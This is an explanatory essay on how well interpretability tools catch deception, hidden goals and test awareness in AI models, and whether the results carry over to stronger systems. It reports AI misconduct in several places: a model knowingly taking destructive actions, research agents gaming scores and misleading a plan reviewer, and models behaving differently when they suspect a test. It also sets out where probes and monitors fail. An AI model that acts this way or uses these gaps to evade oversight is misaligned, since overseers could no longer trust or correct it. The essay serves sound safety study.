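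Researchers can mark answers about planted facts right or wrong, but these are facts that somebody thought of and could put into words, and developers usually plant them with narrow training that may leave unusually clear traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead tested activation tools on ordinary behaviour, by having an AI predict whether an edit to a prompt would change what the model did. None of the three tools improved on reading the transcript alone, although similar tools had helped with planted secrets. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings didn't help. Among edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly named the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

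*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found tasks on which descriptions of activations seemed to add nothing to what a model could learn from the original text. Bazzani and Mossing designed their tests to avoid this problem. They asked Qwen3-8B about the age group or native language of a text's author, or the period in which the text was written. The model usually answered more accurately when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so the activations contained knowledge that it couldn't otherwise report. Claude Opus 4.8, however, did much better from the text alone. A stronger model can sometimes make it unnecessary to read a weaker model's internals, but the strongest model has no stronger one to take this role.

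### When nobody can look up the answer

Safety researchers want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, since that suspicion might make it behave better than usual. The model may never write this down, and there is no record of its suspicions to check an AI interpreter's description against.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the descriptions changed when they should. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 found signs of test awareness more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and generally less often when the researchers rewrote prompts to be more realistic. Strengthening or weakening a direction associated with being tested also had the expected effects. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the autoencoder flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing.

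This is good evidence that the descriptions track something about tests. Šekrst and Geld object that what they track might not be a belief. Activations that represented artificial wording or a familiar exam format would respond to the same changes. A test with completely natural wording would distinguish the two possibilities. A capable model might recognise it from other clues, but a monitor that detected only artificial wording would miss it.

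The measure can also miss awareness that the model states in writing. In an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the autoencoder detected awareness of being tested less often than Opus 4.6 wrote about it. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the written remark showed no sign of awareness.

### New words for concepts that people lack

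These methods produce English, which may be poorly suited to concepts that no English speaker has. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin training the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude and penalise it for drifting far from that style, because some early runs without the initial training on summaries degenerated into garbled text. If a model had an unfamiliar concept, the verbaliser would have to approximate it with familiar words or leave it in the 20–40% of the variance that the description fails to reproduce. Readers would have trouble telling an approximation from an exact description.

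In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words. A useful word would be precise enough to convey what the model represents but general enough to reuse in other situations. To demonstrate, they added a word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it. Using the word in a prompt controlled the length of the model's answers. A second new word made the answers more varied.

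The demonstration shows that a model can learn a new word from people. Because length and variety are ideas people already have, it doesn't show that people can learn a new word from a model. The closest evidence that they can is the chess study, in which grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's concepts from examples. A word would at least let people discuss such a concept and test one another on where it applies, though learning thousands of these words would take a long time.

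In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model could teach its user through conversation, working out what the user already understands and adapting its explanations accordingly. They accept that this approach gives up completeness and is less suited to high-stakes work with possibly deceptive models. A deceptive model could leave important information out of its explanations.

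### Who checks the interpreter?

If only a very capable AI can read another very capable AI's internals, people have to trust the interpreter, because they can't read its internals either. Asking a third AI to check the interpreter raises the same problem.

This problem particularly affects oracles and autoencoders, because they start as copies of the model under suspicion and might share its tendency to conceal things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the verbaliser could still be honest, because its training rewards it for passing on whatever the activation contains. In their audit, a verbaliser that began as a copy of a model trained to hide its goal still revealed the goal, which gives this view some support. But that model had learned to hide one particular thing from users, and that kind of concealment is much easier to overcome than a general strategy of misleading interpreters.

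A copy can also fail without being dishonest. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and deals with oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that models with hidden triggers may be unable to describe those triggers, even though simpler tools can detect them.

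An interpreter unrelated to the model it reads would be less likely to share that model's faults. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* had a Ministral model read activations from Llama 3 and concluded that the approach needs more work. An interpreter trained on an earlier version of the same model may be more practical. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders lose little accuracy on lightly retrained versions of the model they were trained to read. Such an interpreter would help only if the faults arose during the later training.

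The best reply to the regress is that checking a claim can be much easier than finding it. The researchers could confirm that the Russian answers came from bad training data by looking at the data, without having to trust the verbaliser. In another case, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, after a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out its answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph, a separate method, supported this. People can also test a description by editing it. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a planned rhyme and applied the difference to the model's activations, the poem's ending changed to match about half the time.

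Checks like these can test the claims an interpreter makes, but they don't reveal what it leaves out. Finding omissions means reading everything. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to cover transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text so that one description could cover all of it. This helped reveal invented facts that ran through a whole passage, until the stretch became longer than the passage. But it made a secret word harder to recover, because the word was mostly readable at one point in the conversation. A dishonest interpreter could hide this kind of information by giving thousands of accurate descriptions and omitting the one that contained it.

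## Does success on today's models give assurance about stronger ones?

Researchers can test an interpretability method only on existing models, but developers most need assurance about the next model, which may be more capable than any tested so far. Trusting the method on that model means generalizing from the models researchers have tested to one they haven't.

Suppose a team builds 30 test models that each deceive people in some way, and its method catches every one. If the method really misses a fraction $p$ of such models, the chance of a perfect record is

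$$(1-p)^{30}$$

The chance of seeing no misses is 21% if the method misses 5% of deceptive models, and 4% if it misses 10%. The chance falls to 5% at a miss rate of 9.5%, so the team can be 95% confident that its method misses no more than about 10% of deceptive models. Lowering that limit to 1% would take tests on about 300 deceptive models without a miss.

The limit applies only to models from the same population as the 30. If the team made all 30 by retraining one base model, the 30 tests may provide little more evidence than one. A stronger model is outside that population, so its miss rate could be $p+\delta$, and the 30 tests provide no information about $\delta$.

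Other evidence can give assurance about stronger models. Researchers can measure the miss rate in models of many sizes to see whether it rises or falls with size. If they can explain why the method works, they can ask whether the same cause will be present in a stronger model. They can also repeat the tests on each new generation, so they never have to extrapolate very far.

Evidence from repeated tests accumulates slowly because there are few generations of models. If a method has worked in five generations in a row, the chance of failure in the next could still be 45%, by the same reasoning. A better approach is to test the new model directly by planting deceptions in copies of it. The team then doesn't have to assume that the new model resembles the old ones, but it still has to assume that the model's own deceptions would resemble the planted ones.

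### Larger models are usually easier to probe

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on simple examples, such as responses to instructions to be honest or deceptive, and tested them on more realistic situations in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model deceived people. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. The main probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999.

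These deceptions were generally obvious to anyone who read the whole transcript, so the result doesn't show that probes can catch subtler ones. Apollo Research, where the team worked, also notes that the probe responded far less to text unrelated to deception. The probe may partly detect text about deception, whether or not the model is deceiving anyone.

Several teams have found that probes improve with model size. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (*Caught in the Act*, 2025) used probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones written by Llama and Qwen models. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were 70–80% accurate on models with more than 7 billion and over 90% accurate on versions trained to reason. Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) tested 12 models with 0.5 billion to 176 billion parameters and found that the probes' AUROC rose by about 5% for each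 tenfold increase in size. Probes that read a single layer failed completely on some kinds of deception, though combining several layers recovered much of the lost performance.

The most systematic measurements come from Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, using up to a million labelled examples for each of six tasks. They defined a probe's error as 1 minus its AUROC. When the task was to tell true statements from false ones, the error for seven Qwen2.5 models closely followed

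$$E = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The error fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest, which has 72 billion parameters. Larger models also needed far fewer labels. The smallest needed about 8,200 to get halfway from guessing to its best result, and the largest needed about 240.

A measured trend like this could support an extrapolation, and Wu and Wei tested whether it does. They fitted the formula to the smaller models in a family and predicted the error for the next size up. The prediction was within 0.02 of the real value in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. That is a good record, but a miss of 0.02 is large when the error itself is only 0.056, and the test covered only one step up in size at a time. The formula gives an error of 0.033 for a model with a trillion parameters, but such a model would be 14 times as large as any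 that Wu and Wei tested.

The rate of improvement also depends on the model family. Doubling the size cut the error by 24% in Qwen3.5 models but by only 7% in Ministral-3 models. At those rates, a tenfold increase in size would cut the error by about 60% in Qwen3.5 and 21% in Ministral-3. A developer who changes the design or training of its next model can't be sure which rate will apply.

A more basic limitation is that Wu and Wei's labels describe texts, not what the model was trying to do. For their sycophancy task, they wrote conversations in which an assistant agrees with a user's claim, and the probe had to detect when the claim was false. A probe can do this by reading the model's knowledge of the facts. The trend is good evidence that falsehood and harmful content become easier to read in larger models, as truth did in the Llama models, but it provides little evidence about whether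 a model's own intention to deceive also becomes easier to read.

### A detector can stop working as models grow

Detecting deception from a model's outputs seems to get harder as models get larger. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) retrained or prompted models to hide what they knew about a topic such as athletes or wars. They then used a classifier on short stories that each model had written about unrelated subjects to predict whether the model was hiding something.

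Among models with about 8 billion to 12 billion parameters, the classifier was 98% accurate for those that had been retrained, but only 63% accurate for those following instructions. Retraining had damaged the models, making their writing less fluent and more repetitive. For models with 70 billion parameters or more that followed instructions, accuracy was no better than chance, even when the classifier was trained on stories from the same model. Among Qwen3 models following instructions, accuracy fell as size increased.

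A team that had tested only the smaller models might have expected the classifier to remain somewhat useful on larger ones. The experiment can't be compared directly with the probe studies, because it used different tasks and the stories themselves contained no lies. Still, it strengthens the case for looking inside models, because the traces in their writing can disappear.

Probes can show a similar decline, but in at least one case the cause was the probe's training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models instructed by system prompts to answer honestly or falsely. The probes were nearly perfect on responses in an ordinary style. The researchers then had the models write in eight other styles, such as poetry, slang and pirate speech. The table gives AUROC figures from a summary of the paper.

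| Test | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary style | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Eight new styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Four new styles, after training on the other four | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The third row shows that deception was just as readable in the larger model once the probe had been trained on more varied examples. The second row is therefore not strong evidence that deception becomes harder to read in larger models. A trend across sizes can mislead in either direction if every probe was trained on the same narrow data.

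The labels were also imperfect. Models told to answer falsely gave the correct answer 29–41% of the time, so the probe may have detected the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) found that different kinds of deception need different probes. Truth probes similarly failed on sycophantic lying. A future model could deceive people in a way that none of these probes detects.

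### False alarms when the data changes

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when developers use a probe during training. In preference learning, a reviewer chooses the better of two responses and the model learns to produce responses like the preferred one. A cheap reviewer may prefer a convincing lie, so the researchers used a probe to route suspicious responses to a more reliable reviewer.

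They set the probe to flag 99% of the deceptive responses in the training data. After training, the rate of deception that escaped the probe was 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. The larger model was therefore easier to keep honest, but a probe that caught nearly all the deception in the training data still missed a good deal of it in the finished models' responses.

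Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the trend occurs because larger models represent honest and deceptive responses more distinctly. This gives some reason to expect probes to keep working. But larger models are also better at exploiting a reviewer's mistakes, and the more distinct representations may not always outweigh that.

The probes were much less useful when trained on a different dataset. The researchers set each probe to catch 90% of deceptive responses. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on data from the same task wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest responses, while probes trained on two other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% and 14%. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the false alarm rate rose from 1.9% to between 43% and 67%.

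These differences matter because deception is likely to be rare. Suppose a developer checks a million responses from the Llama model, of which 100 are deceptive. Each probe would catch 90 of them. The best would also flag about 3,000 honest responses, which people could review, while the worst would flag about 140,000. The developer could raise a probe's threshold to reduce false alarms, but the probe would then miss more deception.

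Developers can't easily predict how large this problem will be in a new model, because they have no labelled examples of that model's real deceptions. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that a probe trained on text from other models did badly on responses generated by the model being tested. In the worst case, it flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful responses.

### Is planted deception like the real thing?

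Auditing games test whether people can discover a model's goal without being told what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the same kind of goal that led to the chocolate recipes. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the goal, using methods that included SAEs, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not discover it.

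The game shows that people with enough access can find a hidden goal they didn't know about, but it is weak evidence about how often they would. Three successes on three separate models would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%, and the three successful teams all studied the same model. Some of their methods also relied on the training data, which described the flaws. A goal that arose by accident might not have such an obvious source.

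Planted deceptions, like planted secrets, may leave unusually clear traces. Anthropic found in 2024 that simple probes could detect when sleeper agents, models that researchers had trained to behave well until they encountered a trigger, were about to misbehave. Anthropic suggested that the signal might be so clear partly because of how the researchers had inserted the trigger, and left open whether natural deception would produce a similar signal. Ashok and colleagues' retraining also left an obvious trace, because it damaged their models' writing.

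Testing on natural deception would be better, but testers first have to know when it has occurred. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that probes are a reasonable tool for tasks such as detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, because people can check the answer by reading the text. Reading the text doesn't help when deception is visible only inside the model. The cases people can label confidently are those they planted or could have caught without the method, and they can't tell from its results on those cases how well it works on the rest.

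### What developers report about their own models

Developers of frontier models now use interpretability to assess new releases and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model and how it was tested. Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features when assessing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, released that April, *White-Box Interpretability* describes an SAE with features labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

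In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This is useful because a model that knowingly breaks a rule needs a different remedy from one that misunderstands it. But the actions were already visible in the model's behaviour, so the finding shows only that internal evidence can help people interpret a known problem. It doesn't show that such evidence would reveal a problem nobody had noticed.

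Nobody knows everything a new model might be hiding, so developers can't calculate what share of it their methods find. They have to rely partly on experience with earlier models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview lists such experience as one kind of evidence, alongside monitoring of training and an assessment of how well the model can keep secrets.

Such judgments can change quickly. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A few unexpected events can remove much of the assurance provided by a long record of good test results if they show that the tests missed something.

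Test awareness is another source of doubt. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge model scored them for signs that the audited model had recognised a test and let this influence a choice. Clear signs appeared in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

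The objection matters for induction even when no stronger model is involved. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its responses in tests are not a representative sample of its ordinary responses. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that internal signs of test awareness increased steadily with size across 15 models. If that trend continues, behavioural tests will become less informative as models grow, and assessments will depend more on internal evidence.

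### Searching a stand-in for the model

Many interpretability tools, including SAEs and transcoders, produce a simpler stand-in for the model, which Barez and colleagues call a proxy model. People then look for mechanisms in the proxy instead of the model itself. The proxy may produce the same outputs by a different method, so it could miss some of the real model's mechanisms or contain others that the real model lacks.

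Suppose a model behaves honestly until it sees a date after 2030, and researchers train a stand-in for it on text that contains no such dates. The stand-in could match the model perfectly on this text without checking the date. Researchers who then searched the stand-in for the date check would find nothing, however careful they were, because only the original model contains it.

Barez and colleagues argue that finding no deception mechanism in a stand-in therefore doesn't justify calling the real model safe. They recommend stating exactly what a search covered and found, for example that it found no deception circuit among the 10% of components with the most influence. They also suggest changing an internal value in the stand-in, making the corresponding change in the real model, and checking whether the outputs change in the same way. This test gives stronger evidence than matching outputs,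 but researchers can test only the inputs and changes they think of.

Even careful explanations of tiny networks can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe three explanations of how small networks learn group operations, a broad class that includes addition on a clock. Researchers proposed the first in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and a third team showed in 2025 that both had left something out. If experts can overlook part of a network built for one mathematical task, a search of a frontier model that finds no problem could easily have missed one.

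Stronger models could be harder to interpret, since larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. A sufficiently capable model might also come to represent information in ways that are hard to inspect.

### What is an unreliable detector good for?

Neel Nanda concludes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is on course to detect deception in superhuman systems with high reliability. He still favours interpretability as one layer of protection among several. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend combining it with behavioural tests, other safeguards and continued monitoring after release.

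An extra detection method helps less if it misses the same models as the others. If a probe and a behavioural test each miss 10% of deceptive models, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of deceptive models get past both. If they miss the same models, 10% still get through. Checking internals as well as outputs is a reasonable way to make the misses less related, but some causes could make both methods fail. For example, if a model never encounters during testing the situation that would lead it to deceive people, there may be nothing for either method to detect.

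A lie detector can also be useful without catching every lie. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes a model that becomes deceptive, hides this during evaluation and causes harm after release. If a detector catches many of the model's lies during evaluation, developers can see that training went wrong, change it and try again, so they don't have to get it right the first time.

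Finding even one real deception can lead to an improvement, which is a good reason to use imperfect detectors now. It is a weaker reason to trust a model in which the detector finds nothing. If developers keep changing the training until the detector stops flagging deception, they may have removed the deception or selected a model whose deceptions the detector misses. They need separate tests to tell which happened.

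### Could researchers prove that nothing important is hidden?

A guarantee about a new model would reduce the need to extrapolate from earlier ones. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research programme to develop such guarantees using renormalisation, a set of methods from physics that repeatedly average over a system's fine details to work out which quantities still matter at a larger scale.

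Any readable account of a large model has to leave details out. Greenspan and colleagues want to put a limit on how much the missing details could matter. Let $c$ be the features that researchers keep, and let $f$ and $f'$ be any two possible states of the details they discard. For some measurable behaviour $X$, a strict guarantee would have the form

$$|X(c,f)-X(c,f')|\le \varepsilon$$

Suppose $X$ is the probability that a model reveals a password, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. Then nothing in the discarded details could change that probability by more than a tenth of a percentage point, so researchers wouldn't need to understand those details or even name them. An SAE's reconstruction error provides no such limit, because the error can be small on average even if the missing part contains a rare trigger with a large effect.

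The programme is still a proposal. Greenspan and colleagues want to start with toy models whose structure is known, then build a general tool that could do for their approach what the SAE did for superposition. They consider a probabilistic limit more achievable than a strict one, but it would leave some uncertainty about rare events, where a hidden deception would be most likely to occur.

They also acknowledge that neural networks may not separate into important features and harmless details as neatly as many physical systems do. Some details could seem to fade as the description gets coarser but still decisively affect behaviour. The calculations might require too much computing power for frontier models, and guarantees that hold in toy models might weaken in realistic ones. Researchers would also have to express the danger as something they can measure, which is easy for revealing a password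 but much harder for deception, which can take forms nobody has listed.

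## Must interpretability work beyond human-level AI to help with safety?

Guarantees about what a model hides may come too late for the models where they matter most. Until then, people have to rely on imperfect methods of reading models' internals, and researchers disagree about whether those methods must work on models more capable than people. Some think legibility only has to last until AI is roughly as capable as people, because AI can then take over the research. Others think the most serious danger comes from systems more capable than that.

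### Handing the research to AI

If legibility peaks near human level, as Olah guessed, interpretability might stop working soon after AGI. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* argues that it would still be quite useful if AI improves gradually rather than in one leap. Developers would then have some time with systems that are about as capable as people and still legible. They could inspect one thoroughly and use it to help align and interpret a slightly stronger successor, which would do the same for the next.

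OpenAI built a research programme on a similar plan. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever proposed building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and scaling up its work with vast amounts of computation. They planned to check it by automating the search for problems in its behaviour and internals. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, but the plan is still appealing because people would only have to understand one system near their own level, rather than a superintelligence, and each later step would be small.

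Small steps can still add up to a large risk. If each handover preserves good behaviour 95% of the time, and failures are independent, all of ten handovers succeed only about 60% of the time. Developers could improve those odds by catching failures and repeating the step. But the odds could be worse if one generation of models overlooks a flaw and the next inherits both the flaw and the inability to detect it.

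A sudden leap in capability would make the handover plan fail, because developers might go straight from a model too weak to help to one too capable to interpret. An AI that reads another model's internals may also need a safe base model to start from, not just a similar model. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a test in which activation oracles did much worse without a safe base model. The test did not show whether an oracle built on an early version of a model can audit a later version, which is roughly what the handover plan requires.

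### Systems that are dangerous because nobody can read them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that many of the problems with superintelligence won't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. A system that would betray people only once it could win has no reason to do so earlier. It may not even have worked out yet that it would betray them, in which case people who read its internals accurately would find nothing wrong. Yudkowsky also expected a powerful AI's thoughts to be so alien that people wouldn't understand them even if they could see them clearly.

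Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that auditing a model for deception by reading its internals was infeasible and that interpretability on current systems was a poor guide to future ones.

These arguments are strong against inspecting a weak model and inferring that a strong one is safe, but weaker against the handover plan, in which the weak model does some work. They rule out that plan only if any AI able to do useful alignment research is already too dangerous to trust with it. Yudkowsky believed something close to this, and knew of no task an AI could do that would be powerful enough to prevent disaster but weak enough to be safe. Alignment research might be such a task, and this can partly be tested.

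### Winning a race, or using what works

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems in a leading model, and bet that it would exist within 5 to 10 years. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

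If powerful AI arrives on the earliest of those dates, the scan would come at least three years late. Amodei suggested that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years and that they could spend part of it on interpretability, which would shorten the delay but not remove it. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also wrote that partial progress helps, since each advance makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems.

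Google DeepMind's interpretability team went further in that direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team moved away from trying to reverse engineer models completely and now prefers to start from a concrete safety problem, try the simplest method that might work, and measure progress on a task with a checkable result. If a probe catches some misuse, or if suppressing a direction makes a model less aware that it is being tested, developers benefit even if no one ever understands the whole model. On this view, where legibility peaks matters much less. However, the approach gives up the assurance that Amodei's scan was supposed to provide, and people who think a single undetected deception could be fatal won't accept several useful tools as a substitute.

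### Three thresholds

Much of the dispute comes down to the order of three events as models become more capable:

- At level $L$, people can no longer read models well enough to rely on what they find.
- At level $D$, a model that deceives its developers could do grave harm.
- At level $H$, AI is competent and trustworthy enough to take over the research.

There are six possible orders. The table assumes that a trusted AI can keep up with its successors after the handover.

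| Order | What happens | Unprotected stretch |
|---|---|---|
| $H$, $D$, $L$ | AI takes over before deception is dangerous, and people can still check it | None |
| $H$, $L$, $D$ | AI takes over while people can read it, and does the reading when they no longer can | None |
| $D$, $H$, $L$ | People have to catch dangerous deception themselves for a while, but can still read the model they hand over to | None, if their reading is good enough |
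| $L$, $H$, $D$ | People hand over to an AI they can't read, but one whose deceptions couldn't yet do grave harm | None |
| $D$, $L$, $H$ | Reading protects people at first, then fails before AI can take over | From $L$ to $H$ |
| $L$, $D$, $H$ | Reading has already failed when deception becomes dangerous | From $D$ to $H$ |

The length of the unprotected stretch is

$$\max\big(0,\;H-\max(D,L)\big)$$

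Suppose that on an invented scale of capability, deception becomes dangerous at 40, legibility fails at 60 and AI can take over at 75. The unprotected stretch, where deception is dangerous and models are illegible, is 15 points long. Tools that kept models legible up to 70 would cut it to 5. If legibility instead fails at 40 and deception becomes dangerous at 60, the stretch is still 15 points, but extending legibility to 50 doesn't shorten it, because models at that level aren't dangerous yet. Tools would have to extend legibility by more than 20 points to help.

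The formula doesn't include human level as a threshold. If deception becomes dangerous before the handover, legibility has to last until the handover. Interpretability has to work beyond human level only if the handover comes after AI passes that level. Supporters of the handover plan expect it to come early enough. Yudkowsky's arguments fit the last row, where legibility fails first and trustworthy help comes last or never.

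The three levels aren't independent, though. Reading an AI's internals is one of the main ways to establish that it is trustworthy, so if legibility fails first, $H$ may move further away. Developers also can't tell which levels their model has passed, because finding no deception is consistent with two situations that call for opposite decisions. The model could be below $D$, with nothing dangerous to find, or above both $D$ and $L$, with something dangerous that the team can't see.

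### Judging research is harder than proving theorems

Real models are much better at some tasks than others, although the discussion so far has treated capability as a single scale with "human level" somewhere along it. AI has solved mathematical problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but it is much less clear that it can judge which safety research is worth doing.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this using 135 proposals for safety research written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.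 Some models that were among the best at general agentic work did no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The task wasn't easy for people either. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers took only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

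Using human preferences as the answer key has a deeper problem, which is that a model with better judgment than the researchers would also be marked wrong when it disagreed with them. But some of the models' errors were clear. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the rubric in their instructions warned against this.

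Other tests give conflicting results about which parts of research AI is bad at. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *TasteVal* (2026) likewise ranked the best model above human experts at designing experiments for a fixed problem. By contrast, *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals with the papers researchers later published, and found that models could take up a field's tasks and methods but rarely arrived at its concrete approaches.

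The tests may disagree because *IdeaTaste* defines success as matching what people did next and the others don't. There is more support for the idea that models are better at proposing research than at judging it. *rTaste* (2026) found that about three in five of the experiments the larger models proposed met the standard, but found no evidence that the experiment an agent picked was better than the first one it had written.

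### What automated alignment researchers can do

AI does far better when somebody has built a test it can use to improve its work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 one failure at a time to fix in a small open model. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy and power seeking. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the score and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours.

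The agents improved the models on all ten. Chen and colleagues found that the best method for each closed part of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, from 26% of it for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight human researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports 85% for the agents and 20% for people. The people had up to eight hours each and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so the comparison mostly shows the value of fast feedback. Still, agents that started from a human idea did no better than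 agents that chose their own direction, which suggests that they didn't need human help choosing one.

One experiment comes close to a real handover. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best raised the early Opus 4.8's score on an automated audit to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is direct evidence that a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one.

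This isn't evidence that the stronger model was trustworthy, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that supplied the final score, and the audit examined behaviour, not internals. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made the model more aware of being tested, which reduces the risk that it learned to behave well only in audits. But that check would miss awareness the model didn't reveal.

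Earlier work had the same strength and limit. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising AI that knows more than they do. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents scored 0.97 on one dataset, at a cost of about $18,000. A score of 1 means the strong model does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. But computing the score requires correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman model wouldn't have.

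The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in the study by Chen and colleagues. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. The monitor was itself an Opus 4.8 model, so the true number could be higher.

### What uneven ability does to the argument

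AI becomes able to take over different parts of alignment research at different times. It may already have passed $H$ for finding training methods when a good test exists, but still be well short of it for deciding whether a model is hiding something. AI also falls short on broader tests. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concluded from early evidence that it can't, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six leading models met the standard that the research organisation Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

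Handing over only part of the research to AI would still be useful. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that AI could do much of the experimental work on methods for evaluating research, including better oversight and better ways to detect scheming (deceiving people in pursuit of a hidden goal). In interpretability, agents could build probes and test feature descriptions, where results are easy to check. That work could help people make the judgments that are harder to check, which would bring AI closer to taking on those judgments too.

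Partial automation could make Amodei's race harder to win, however. Suppose AI makes all the checkable work in a field nearly instant, and people do the rest at their usual pace. If a fraction $p$ of the work is checkable, the whole field speeds up by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

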